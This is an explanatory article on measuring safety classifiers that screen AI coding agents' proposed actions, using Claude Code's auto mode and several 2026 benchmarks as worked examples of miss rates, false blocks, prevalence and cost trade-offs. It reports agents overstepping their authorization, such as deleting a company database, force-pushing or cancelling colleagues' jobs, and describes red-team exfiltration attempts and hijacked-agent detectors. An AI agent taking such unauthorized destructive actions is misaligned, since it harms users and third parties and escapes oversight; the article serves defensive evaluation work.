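# Evaluating safety classifiers for rare destructive actions: miss rates, confidence bounds, abstention and data splits

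## What an action gate decides, and what counts as a miss

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can carry out tasks as well as give advice about them. A coding agent repairing a failing deployment may read log files, edit a configuration, query a database and restart a service. Each of these steps is a tool call, and an action is one tool call that an agent proposes. Most actions are routine and easy to reverse, but some are neither. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, Euronews, 2026) reports that a coding agent wiped the database and backups of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, without asking anyone, according to the firm's founder. He later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

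A gate checks an agent's proposed action before it runs. It consists of a safety classifier, which is a model that judges whether an action is dangerous, and the fixed rules around that classifier. The gate can allow the action or block it. If it blocks the action, the agent normally receives a notice and may look for another way. The gate can also abstain, which means passing the action to a person or a slower check.

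### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which has published the design and error rates of the agent's action gate. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company worries that people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. Some users turn the prompts off altogether. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic unchains Claude Code with auto mode* (2026), Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 to let a classifier answer in the user's place.

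In the launch version, an action passed through up to three tiers. The first allowed a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, plus any command patterns the user had chosen to always allow. The second allowed edits to files inside the project folder, because version control makes those easy to review. The third was the classifier, which checked everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, and file operations elsewhere on the disk. Claude Code also suspended any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as blanket shell access, because it would have let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the classifier.

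The early tiers save time, but they can also let a dangerous action through. Anthropic's configuration guide warns that even a narrow rule can allow a destructive argument that its author did not foresee. Testing the classifier alone will not find these cases. They count toward the end-to-end miss rate, which covers the whole system and also includes dangerous actions that a human reviewer wrongly approves.

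The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized Anthropic model. It received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not argue for its action, and removed tool outputs because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. The prompt contained more than twenty block rules (such as rules against mass deletion of cloud storage or switching off logs), some exceptions, and guidance on how to tell what the user had authorized.

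It worked in two stages. Stage 1 gave a one-word answer, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer was no, the action ran. Otherwise, stage 2 took the same input with a different final instruction, reasoned step by step, and decided whether to block the action.

Neither stage could refer an action to the user, although stage 1 considered alone does abstain in a sense, since its "yes" only sends the action to a slower check. Under rules outside the classifier, Claude Code stopped and consulted the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users can also write "ask" rules, which force a prompt for chosen commands before they reach the classifier.

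### When an allowed action is a miss

An action is labelled dangerous under a stated rule if it would cause serious or irreversible harm that the user did not authorize. A miss is a dangerous action that the gate allows to run.

The text of a command seldom settles whether the user authorized it. A force-push overwrites the history of a shared code repository. Under the rules in Anthropic's guide, a request to "force-push this branch" authorizes one, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not, so the same command can be harmless in one session and dangerous in another. The agent's reasons don't affect the label. An agent told to "cancel my job" may cancel a colleague's job because it mistook a similar name for the right one, or because it followed hidden instructions in a web page. The gate should block the action in both cases.

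A user can also authorize a command without authorizing all its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases where auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One command ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database migration that also dropped three tables. Both are misses if the loss was serious, because nobody had agreed to it. A labeller who only compared the command with the request would have marked both decisions correct.

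Actions that break a rule the gate never saw are harder to classify. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the gates of three coding agents on 143 actions that fell outside the user's authority according to a benchmark's reference answers. (This category is wider than "dangerous", since an out-of-scope action need not do serious harm.) Of these actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output, such as a rule that the agent may delete only the user's own files. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, miss rates fell from 67–92%, depending on the product, to 8–26%. An evaluation can reasonably still count such actions as misses, because a colleague whose files are deleted is harmed whether or not the gate had seen the rule. But the high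 miss rate then reflects vague requests as much as the gate's performance, and a better classifier may not lower it.

### The confusion matrix and its rates

An evaluator tests a gate on labelled actions and records the results in a confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of label and verdict. In standard terms such as "false positive", "positive" means "dangerous".

| | Gate blocks | Gate allows |
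|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | C: catch (true positive) | M: miss (false negative) |
| Harmless action | W: false block (false positive) | R: correct pass (true negative) |

With the four letters standing for counts, and the upright bar meaning "given that", the basic rates are:

- Miss rate = M / (C + M) = P(allowed | dangerous)
- False-block rate = W / (W + R) = P(blocked | harmless)
- Prevalence = (C + M) / (C + M + W + R) = P(dangerous)
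- Precision = C / (C + W) = P(dangerous | blocked)
- False omission rate = M / (M + R) = P(dangerous | allowed)

Recall is one minus the miss rate. If the gate can abstain, the confusion matrix gains a third column for abstentions, and the dangerous actions in that column still count in the denominator of the miss rate.

A miss rate is hard to interpret without the false-block rate. Yang and colleagues replayed recorded actions to Claude Code's gate with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier. Misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but the new model had refused all 197 requests that reached stage 2, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. In another part of the test, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 authorized actions.

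The miss rate and the false omission rate are easy to confuse. Both have M on top, but the miss rate divides it by all dangerous actions and the false omission rate by all allowed ones. Write m for the miss rate, f for the false-block rate and p for prevalence. Bayes' rule then connects the two:

false omission rate = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·(1 − f))

Anthropic's figures for auto mode at launch were m = 17% and f = 0.4%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous (a prevalence invented for this example), a million actions include 1,000 dangerous ones, and the gate allows 170 of them. It also allows about 995,000 harmless actions, so the false omission rate, the share of allowed actions that are dangerous, is roughly one in 5,900. That rate sounds low even though the gate allows 17% of the dangerous actions. With no gate, the rate would be one in 1,000, which may sound tolerable too. If only one action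 in 100,000 is dangerous, the false omission rate drops to about one in 590,000, although the gate is no better at detecting dangerous actions.

Precision also changes with prevalence. In the first case, the gate blocks 830 dangerous actions and about 4,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 17%. In the second case, its precision is about 0.2%.

A statistical guarantee for a gate concerns either P(allowed | dangerous) or P(dangerous | allowed). "The gate allows at most 5% of dangerous actions" is a guarantee of the first kind, and an evaluator can test it on dangerous actions alone, provided they resemble those in real use. To check a guarantee of the second kind, such as "At most one allowed action in 10,000 is dangerous", the evaluator needs either the prevalence of dangerous actions in real use or a labelled sample of the actions the gate allowed. If dangerous actions are rare enough,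 a gate can satisfy the second guarantee while missing all of them.

### Anthropic's test of the launch version

Anthropic measured auto mode's false-block rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It measured the miss rate on two other sets of actions. The first was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. Either an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The second was 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration (sending private data to an outsider), many of them disguised.

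| Test set | Actions | Rate | Stage 1 alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real internal traffic | 10,000 | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic exfiltration | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The figures for stage 1 alone treat each of its flags as a block. In the full system, an action is blocked only if both stages flag it, so stage 2 can lift a block but never add one. Adding stage 2 can therefore reduce false blocks, but it can also increase misses. It is worth adding if it lifts a much larger share of the wrong blocks than of the right ones. As a rough estimate from the table, stage 2 cleared about 95% of the harmless calls that stage 1 had flagged, about 11% of the flagged overeager actions and about 4% of the flagged exfiltration attempts.

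The misses that Anthropic examined partly explain why it clears any of those. In most of them, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous, such as a force-push or a deletion, but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as permission for a force-push that the user had never mentioned. A classifier told to err toward blocking blocks actions with such partial permission, while one that reasons carefully gives the permission some weight, sometimes too much. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

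At the hypothetical prevalence of one in 1,000, stage 2 prevents about 81,000 false blocks per million actions but lets through about 100 more dangerous actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. A false block in auto mode usually makes the agent retry once, whereas a miss can lead to the loss of a production database. But if a gate stops one harmless action in twelve, users may go back to running without one. Anthropic judges that a 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, and arguably a step back for those who carefully check every action.

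The 17% deserves more attention than the 5.7% because it comes from actions an agent actually tried to take. It is also less certain, since it corresponds to only about 9 misses in 52 and so has wide confidence bounds. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses in 52 (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so it may be an average over repeated runs. Anthropic also considered recall on this same set when tuning stage 1, which probably makes the stage 1 result look better than it is. The set also excludes any overeager action that no employee noticed.

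If the 10,000 calls include file reads and project edits, which the first two tiers let through automatically, then the false-block rate among actions the classifier itself judges is higher than 0.4%.

The three sets also don't form a single confusion matrix. Combining the 52 overeager actions with the ordinary traffic gives about 43 correct blocks and 40 false ones, a precision of 52%. Using the 1,000 synthetic attempts instead gives a precision of 96%. Both values depend on how many dangerous cases the evaluator happened to collect, and Anthropic sensibly reported neither.

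These figures all describe the gate as it was in March 2026, when it was a research preview. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might still allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it had too little information about the environment. Auto mode has since become the default, first on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026) and later for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan (Anthropic's *Permission modes*). The classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 unless the user's setup specifies another model. Before a command that could discard unsaved work in a repository, Claude Code shows the classifier what would be lost. Some rules, such as the one against exfiltration, now apply even when the user asks for the action. Anthropic has also run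 newer tests, including a comparison with human reviewers.

In the original task runs by Yang and colleagues, a later version of Claude Code's gate, running on Sonnet 5, allowed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%). This is much worse than the March result, but it isn't evidence that the gate declined, because the classifier, the tasks and the labelling rule had all changed, and most of the actions in the study broke rules the gate had not been given.

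## Choosing the metric: why overall accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. When dangerous actions are rare, it can rank a useful gate below no gate at all. It is still a very common way to score binary classifiers. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences, and accuracy was the most common metric at two of them.

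The launch figures for Claude Code's auto mode were a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate. We can apply these rates to a million actions, again assuming that one in 1,000 is dangerous.

| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |
| Harmless actions | 3,996 | 995,004 | 999,000 |

The gate classifies 995,834 actions correctly, so its accuracy is 99.58%. A gate that allows everything is wrong only about the 1,000 dangerous actions, so its accuracy is 99.9%. The real gate scores lower because it prevents 830 misses but adds 3,996 false blocks, and accuracy counts every error the same. A gate is more accurate than one that allows everything only if more than half of the actions it blocks are dangerous, which means a precision above 50%. Here precision is only about 17%.

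### How each metric moves with prevalence

Few operators know how common dangerous actions are in their own traffic. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude judged 0.8% of about a million sampled tool calls by customers' agents to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Users presumably wanted most of those actions, so one dangerous action in 100 is probably a high guess for ordinary work. The next table varies the prevalence and keeps the gate's two error rates fixed.

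| | 1 in 2 (balanced test) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| False-block rate | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy | 91.3% | 99.43% | 99.58% | 99.60% |
| Accuracy of allowing everything | 50% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| Precision | 99.5% | 68% | 17% | 0.2% |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.004 |
| False omission rate | 14.6% | 0.17% | 0.017% | 0.00017% |

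The miss rate and the false-block rate do not change with prevalence because each comes from a single row of the confusion matrix. The other metrics combine both rows, so they depend on the mix of dangerous and harmless actions. Accuracy rises slightly as prevalence falls, because it approaches one minus the false-block rate when dangerous actions become rare. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls along with precision.

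Evaluators often build test sets with similar numbers of dangerous and harmless cases. In use, at a prevalence of one in 1,000, the gate checks 999 harmless actions for each dangerous one, so many more of the actions it blocks are harmless. The same gate therefore has a precision of 99.5% in the balanced test and 17% in use.

The classic account of this effect comes from intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in computer logs. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector flags all 20 and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about alarms long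 before they became that unreliable. Axelsson also noted that when the detector is silent, the chance that nothing is wrong is close to 100%, however poor the detector, so a low false omission rate (the share of unflagged records that are intrusions) doesn't show that a detector is good.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. That conclusion applies only partly to action gates. A false block in auto mode usually leads only to a retry, so a precision of 17% is tolerable. It is much less tolerable if the gate sends flagged actions to a person, who would see nearly five harmless actions for every dangerous one and might start approving them by habit.

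Recent tests of agent monitors often don't account for how precision depends on the share of attacks in the data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They also tested their own detectors on records of whole sessions. One caught 77% of the hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of about 80% on the nearly balanced test set. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

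The choice of harmless sessions also affected precision. At the same 2%, the detector's precision was 11.7% against ordinary harmless sessions but 3.9% against "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. So the false-block rate depends on which harmless cases the evaluator collected, even though it doesn't depend on prevalence.

Bayes' rule can convert precision from one prevalence to another if the error rates are known. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector averaged 95.5% precision on two pools of data in which most cases were positive. On a third pool, where 10.5% of cases were positive, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula gives. The assumed prevalence still has to be plausible. *StepShield* (2026) reports 60% precision for a monitor of rogue agents "at realistic base rates", meaning that 8.1% of cases are rogue.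 With the same error rates and one rogue case in 1,000, precision would be below 2%.

### Why the area under the ROC curve is not enough

Many classifiers give each action a score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but also blocks more harmless ones. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-block rate at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

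Unlike accuracy, AUC has the advantage of not changing with prevalence. But a gate in use runs at a single operating point, meaning one pair of miss rate and false-block rate, and AUC does not determine that pair. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for judging whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set, with two language models. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the AUC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Using the prompt's yes-or-no verdicts, the Llama version caught 90% of hijacked sessions and the Claude version 88%, but they flagged 17% and 4% of harmless sessions respectively. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, precision would be about 10% for the Llama version and 32% for the Claude version. The 32% is based on only about 15 false alarms and could plausibly be anything from 20% to 59%.

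Flores and colleagues also raise a more theoretical objection, which they take from the statistician David Hand. AUC amounts to an average cost over many thresholds, weighted by how often the model produces each score. The relative importance of misses and false blocks therefore depends on the model's scores, when the people who bear the consequences should set it. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) recommends stating the target as an operating point, such as at most 10% false blocks at a miss rate of 5%.

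### Putting a cost on each error

Let C_M be the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false block. With m, f and p again standing for the miss rate, the false-block rate and prevalence, the expected cost per action is

p·m·C_M + (1 − p)·f·C_F

In the example, a million actions cost 170·C_M + 3,996·C_F with the gate and 1,000·C_M without it. The gate is worth having if 830·C_M is greater than 3,996·C_F, so the break-even ratio of C_M to C_F is about 4.8. Accuracy amounts to setting this ratio at 1, which is why "allow everything" came out ahead. In general:

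break-even ratio = (1 − p)·f / (p·(1 − m))

The break-even ratio is about 0.5 at a prevalence of one in 100 and about 480 at one in 100,000. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a study of defect detection on power lines, therefore recommends that researchers state the assumed prevalence whenever they report the ratio.

The same arithmetic can compare two operating points. In the example, using only stage 1 of auto mode's classifier (6.6% misses, 8.5% false blocks) would produce 104 fewer misses and about 80,900 more false blocks than using both stages. Stage 1 alone is the better choice only if a miss does more harm than about 780 false blocks. Assuming each false block wastes half a minute, 780 of them waste six and a half hours of work. Losing a production database is far worse than that, but losing an afternoon's edits may not be. The 780 figure is rough because it depends on a difference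 of about five actions out of 52.

The formula also assumes that every false block does the same amount of harm, which fails at the extreme. Above a ratio of roughly 14,000, the formula's best policy is to block everything. That would make the agent useless, and its users would switch the gate off long before that point.

Elkan (2001) warns in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. For instance, a correct block also makes the agent retry, and counting those retries raises the break-even ratio in the example from 4.8 to 5.8.

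Elkan also derives the best threshold for a classifier that outputs the probability of danger. If correct verdicts have zero cost, the gate should block whenever that probability is at least C_F / (C_F + C_M). At a cost ratio of 780, the threshold is 0.13%, so the gate should block many actions that are almost certainly harmless. The probability has to reflect how common dangerous actions are in actual use. If a classifier trained on data in which half the actions are dangerous gives a score of 90%, Elkan's correction reduces the probability of danger to about 0.9% when one action in 1,000 is dangerous.

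### When nobody can state the cost

Feng, Zhou and Tong object in *Imbalanced classification* (2020) that putting a value on errors is sometimes "difficult or immoral". For example, it is hard to say how many retries are worth accepting to avoid losing a hospital's only copy of its patient records.

A rough range for the ratio is often enough. In the example, the two stages together are better than both stage 1 alone and no gate at every ratio between 4.8 and 780, so the operator does not need an exact value within that range. If the best option changes within the plausible range, an evaluator can average the expected cost over that range, as *Partial VOROS* (2025) does.

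The operator can also choose a gate without stating how much worse a miss is than a false block. In the Neyman-Pearson approach, which comes from hypothesis testing, the operator sets the highest miss rate they will tolerate and picks the gate with the fewest false blocks among those that meet it. With a limit of 20%, the operator would choose the two stages together. With a limit of 10%, only stage 1 alone qualifies, and with a limit of 5% neither does. The operator can apply this limit without knowing the prevalence.

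Setting a limit on the miss rate still requires a value judgment. An operator who chooses 10% over 20% acts as if a miss were at least 780 times as bad as a false block. This ratio is worth working out before settling on a limit. If dangerous actions become ten times as common, ten times as many will get through at the same miss rate, so the operator should reconsider the limit when the agent gets new tools or new kinds of work.

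A strict limit on misses can lead a classifier to block many harmless instructions. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 written instructions, 35 of them malicious. One model, Gemma-2-9B, had an AUC of 0.813, and with a threshold calibrated to keep misses under 10%, it missed 1% of the malicious instructions and blocked 78% of the harmless ones. This is partly because the threshold was set cautiously to allow for having so few malicious examples. But choosing a threshold that just meets the limit on the available data is not cautious enough. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, chose thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated data sets with a limit of 5%, and about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate above the limit.

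### Weighting misses by severity

So far every miss has counted the same, but one missed action may destroy an hour's edits and another a company's only backup. Errors in medical triage also vary in severity. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models in Nigerian primary care, assigns a penalty of 20 for treating a patient locally who needs emergency referral, 5 or 8 for less serious under-referrals, and 1 to 3 for unnecessary referrals.

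An evaluator can do the same for a gate by giving each dangerous action a weight and dividing the total weight of the misses by the total weight of all dangerous actions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 dangerous actions in the example are catastrophic, with a weight of 20, and the other 900 have a weight of 1. The plain miss rate is 17% however the 170 misses are distributed, but the weighted miss rate is 12% if 10 of them are catastrophic and 52% if 70 are.

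The weights are a judgment call, and changing them can change which gate looks best, so the evaluator should fix them before seeing any results. Ratings on a scale can't simply be used as weights. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of tool calls from 1 to 10, but a 10 is not necessarily ten times as bad as a 1. Large weights also make the weighted rate noisy, because it then depends heavily on a few cases. Here, the 100 catastrophic actions carry 69% of the total weight. It is safer to publish the misses at each severity level and treat the weighted rate as a supplement. An operator can also set a separate limit for each level, such as 1% for catastrophic actions and 20% for the rest, if there are enough catastrophic cases to test the 1% limit.

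### The numbers a report should give

Accuracy, F1 and AUC are optional. To judge a gate, a reader needs at least the following:

- The number of misses out of the number of dangerous actions tested, for each source and severity level. "About 9 of 52 real overeager actions" is more informative than "17%".
- The number of false blocks out of the number of harmless actions tested, such as "about 40 of 10,000", with a note on where those actions came from and how many resembled dangerous ones.
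- The number of abstentions, separately for dangerous and harmless actions.
- The model version, prompt and threshold, and whether the evaluator fixed them before the test.
- A plausible range for the prevalence in use, with precision and the expected misses and false blocks per million actions at each end. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends such a range for precision, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026) already gives precision at a stated prevalence together with the miss rate.
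- The cost ratio or tolerated miss rate behind the choice of operating point.

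## Collecting and labelling dangerous test cases

Measuring a miss rate requires dangerous actions to test on, but these are rare in ordinary traffic. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, finding 200 dangerous ones means labelling about 200,000 actions. Most evaluators therefore get their cases from other sources, each with its own bias.

| Source | What its miss rate describes | Main selection bias |
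|---|---|---|
| Logged incidents | Harm that someone noticed and reported | If a gate was running, the log holds only what it missed |
| Actions users denied | Dangerous actions that a person recognized | Leaves out the ones people overlook |
| Staged tasks | What a particular agent does in situations a designer chose | Designers choose situations where agents tend to go wrong |
| Synthetic commands | Commands that look dangerous out of context | Favours well-known patterns |
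| Red-team cases | Attacks that one team found with a given effort | Attackers look for the gate's weak points |

Incident reports describe real harm, but few make usable test cases. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) started from 16,586 issues that users had filed about coding models and agent frameworks, and confirmed 547 as safety problems. Public reports often omit the user's exact prompt, and without it a labeller can't tell what the user had authorized. Incident reports also can't be used to evaluate the gate that was running at the time, because every destructive action in them got past it and the measured miss rate would always be 100%.

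An experiment by Anthropic in August 2026 shows how much a test set built from user denials can be biased. 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands. Auto mode, given the same 1,053 commands, allowed 116 (11%), including 6 of the 143 that testers had refused (4%) and 110 of the 910 they had approved (12%). An evaluator who had collected only the refused commands would have reported a miss rate of 4% instead of 11%, because the commands that people notice are also easier for the classifier. The testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so denials come disproportionately from the start of sessions. Users sometimes refuse an action because they would prefer another approach, so someone still has to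 label each denied action.

In a staged task, an agent works in a sandbox where it could easily go too far. For example, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to tidy a folder that also held the only copy of some production passwords. The evaluator knows the right answer and can run the task as often as needed. However, designers keep the informative tasks. Qu and colleagues admitted a scenario only if a scripted overeager agent set off more of its traps than a scripted cautious one. Because of this selection, the results don't show how often such situations arise at work.

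Synthetic commands are easy to produce, but the choice of collection can determine which checker looks better. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew its dangerous shell commands mainly from public attack collections. On its main test set, the paper's own checker caught 76% of the dangerous commands and a list of 22 text patterns caught 17%. On a collection of published exploits, the pattern list scored higher, with an F1 of 0.82 against the checker's 0.66, because exploit code repeats a few stereotyped destructive phrases.

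Red-team cases come from people who are trying to get past the gate. Apollo Research, an AI-safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. The 7% depends on how long and how skilfully the team searched. Attacks developed against one gate are likely to be harder for that gate than for others, so they are a poor basis for ranking gates.

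### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Three tests of auto mode from spring 2026 used the same classifier model. It missed about 9 of Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions, 57 of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, and 64 of 91 unsafe actions in AmPermBench, a staged benchmark described below. Together, these are about 130 misses in 1,143 cases, or 11%. If Anthropic had generated only 100 exfiltration attempts and the classifier had missed the same 5.7% of them, the pooled miss rate would have been 32%, because easy cases would have made up a smaller share of the total.

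A meaningful overall rate weights each source by the share of dangerous actions in real use that resemble it:

overall miss rate = w₁·m₁ + w₂·m₂ + …

Here each m is the miss rate on one source and each w is that source's share. Few operators know these shares, which can change quickly. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 reported incidents. Nobody attacked the agent in 13 of the 63 incidents in 2025 and 77 of the 136 in the first ten months of 2026. An evaluator who took weights from the 2025 reports would have given these accidents about a fifth of the total weight, but they made up more than half of the 2026 incidents. If the evaluator cannot justify a set of weights, it is better to report the miss rate for each source separately.

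### Labelling by a stated rule

Deleting a branch (a separate line of work on the same code) from a shared repository can be harmless or dangerous, like the force-push described earlier. It is harmless if the user owns the branch and asked for its deletion by name, but after a request to "clean up old branches" the same command may destroy a colleague's unfinished work. In a case Anthropic describes, adapted from its internal incident log, an agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those matching a pattern and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

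A test case has to include the user's request and the relevant facts along with the command. *SudoBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of cases, one permitted and one forbidden. Without the authorization information, the models could not tell the two cases in a pair apart, and ten leading models passed both only 5.8% of the time. The command lists in *CARE* have a related weakness, because they count deleting everything in the system's log folder as dangerous even though an administrator might have asked for it.

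*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a gate distinguishes authorized uses of an operation from unauthorized ones. Each of its 50 scenarios places one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts, two that authorize it and two that don't. A gate whose verdict depends only on the operation gives the same verdict in all four contexts and is right in exactly two.

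The labelling rule should specify how much harm counts as serious, whose permission is needed, whether side effects count, and what to do when the record is unclear. *DreamGuard* (2026) requires a concrete hazard, not just a sensitive-looking action, and drops a case from its step-by-step tests if the record doesn't show where the hazard began. But unclear cases are probably also the hardest for gates to classify, so an evaluator who excludes them should report how many there were and give the miss rate with and without them.

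Harm and authorization are easier to label separately. When Anthropic reviewed flagged Claude Code sessions, it had a model grade the severity of harm from 0 to 10 (deleting rows from a production database was a 7) and grade, on another scale, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. With two grades, an evaluator can later change the cut-off for "serious" without relabelling the cases.

### AmPermBench: the classifier and the whole gate

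*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 with AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts in which a user asks an agent to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The prompts vary in how explicit the request is, how many objects it could refer to, and whether it concerns a high-impact environment. For each prompt, a mechanical rule permits only the targets that match the user's ticket number, ownership and environment. An action that affects anything else is labelled unsafe.

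The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, so the end-to-end miss rate was 81.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. Only 91 of the unsafe actions reached the classifier, which allowed 64 of them, or 70.3%.

If a share s of dangerous actions reaches the classifier, and the classifier misses a share c of those, then before any human review

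end-to-end miss rate = s·c + (1 − s)

In AmPermBench, only 64% of dangerous actions reached the classifier (s = 64%), so the end-to-end miss rate would have been 36% even with a perfect classifier. The classifier-only rate is the one to use when comparing two classifiers or prompts, but deciding whether to give an agent access to production requires the end-to-end rate. The false-block rate is lower end to end than for the classifier alone. Auto mode blocked 19.8% of all safe actions but 31.9% of those that reached the classifier, because the gate allowed every action that skipped it.

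Ji and colleagues say that neither miss rate is directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They attribute the gap to this difference in workload, not to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. The mix of tasks within the benchmark also affects the miss rate. Of the 142 unsafe actions, 84 were deletions of stored files, and auto mode missed 93% of those, compared with 53% of the 32 unsafe job cancellations. Giving the four kinds of task equal weight would lower the overall miss rate to about 75%.

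### Misses that depend on an unstated rule

In AmPermBench, the classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it evaluated and 32% of the safe ones, so its decisions did not predict the labels. Either it judged these actions very poorly or it lacked the information that the labels depended on.

The November 2026 study by Yang and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They ran the same 128 tasks on three coding agents, each with its own gate, and labelled an action out of scope if it touched a target outside the benchmark's permitted set.

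| Product | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each gate judged only the actions its own agent proposed, so the table doesn't rank the gates. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

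Of the 143 out-of-scope labels, 132 depended on the unstated rules described earlier. In the benchmark's vaguest wording, the user asks the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, leaving out the word "my". The reference answer still permits cancelling only the user's own jobs, but a careful person could read the request as covering a colleague's job too.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and replayed the recorded actions. One rule limited deletions to artifacts in the development environment that belonged to the user and to one software component. Miss rates fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. (The starting rates differ a little from those in the table because verdicts vary between runs.) False-block rates also fell, to 2% or 3%. If the rules had only made the gates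 more cautious, false blocks would have risen, so the gates could distinguish most of the permitted actions from the forbidden ones once they had the rules.

Some of the remaining misses occurred because the gates lacked information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in earlier tool output that the gates of Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read. When the researchers ran the same procedure with nine models, the miss rate was 9% with the rules stated and 2% when the models could also see tool outputs. Other misses were errors of judgement. In one run, Codex's gate rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them.

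The original misses could be errors by the classifier or errors in the labels. The labels may be at fault because nobody could have worked out the rule from what the classifier was given. But under auto mode's instructions, as Anthropic describes them, anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. By that standard, a gate should stop an agent that is guessing which jobs to cancel, even if the gate has no information about who owns them. However, some guesses about a vague request are right, and a gate that stopped every guess would block those too.

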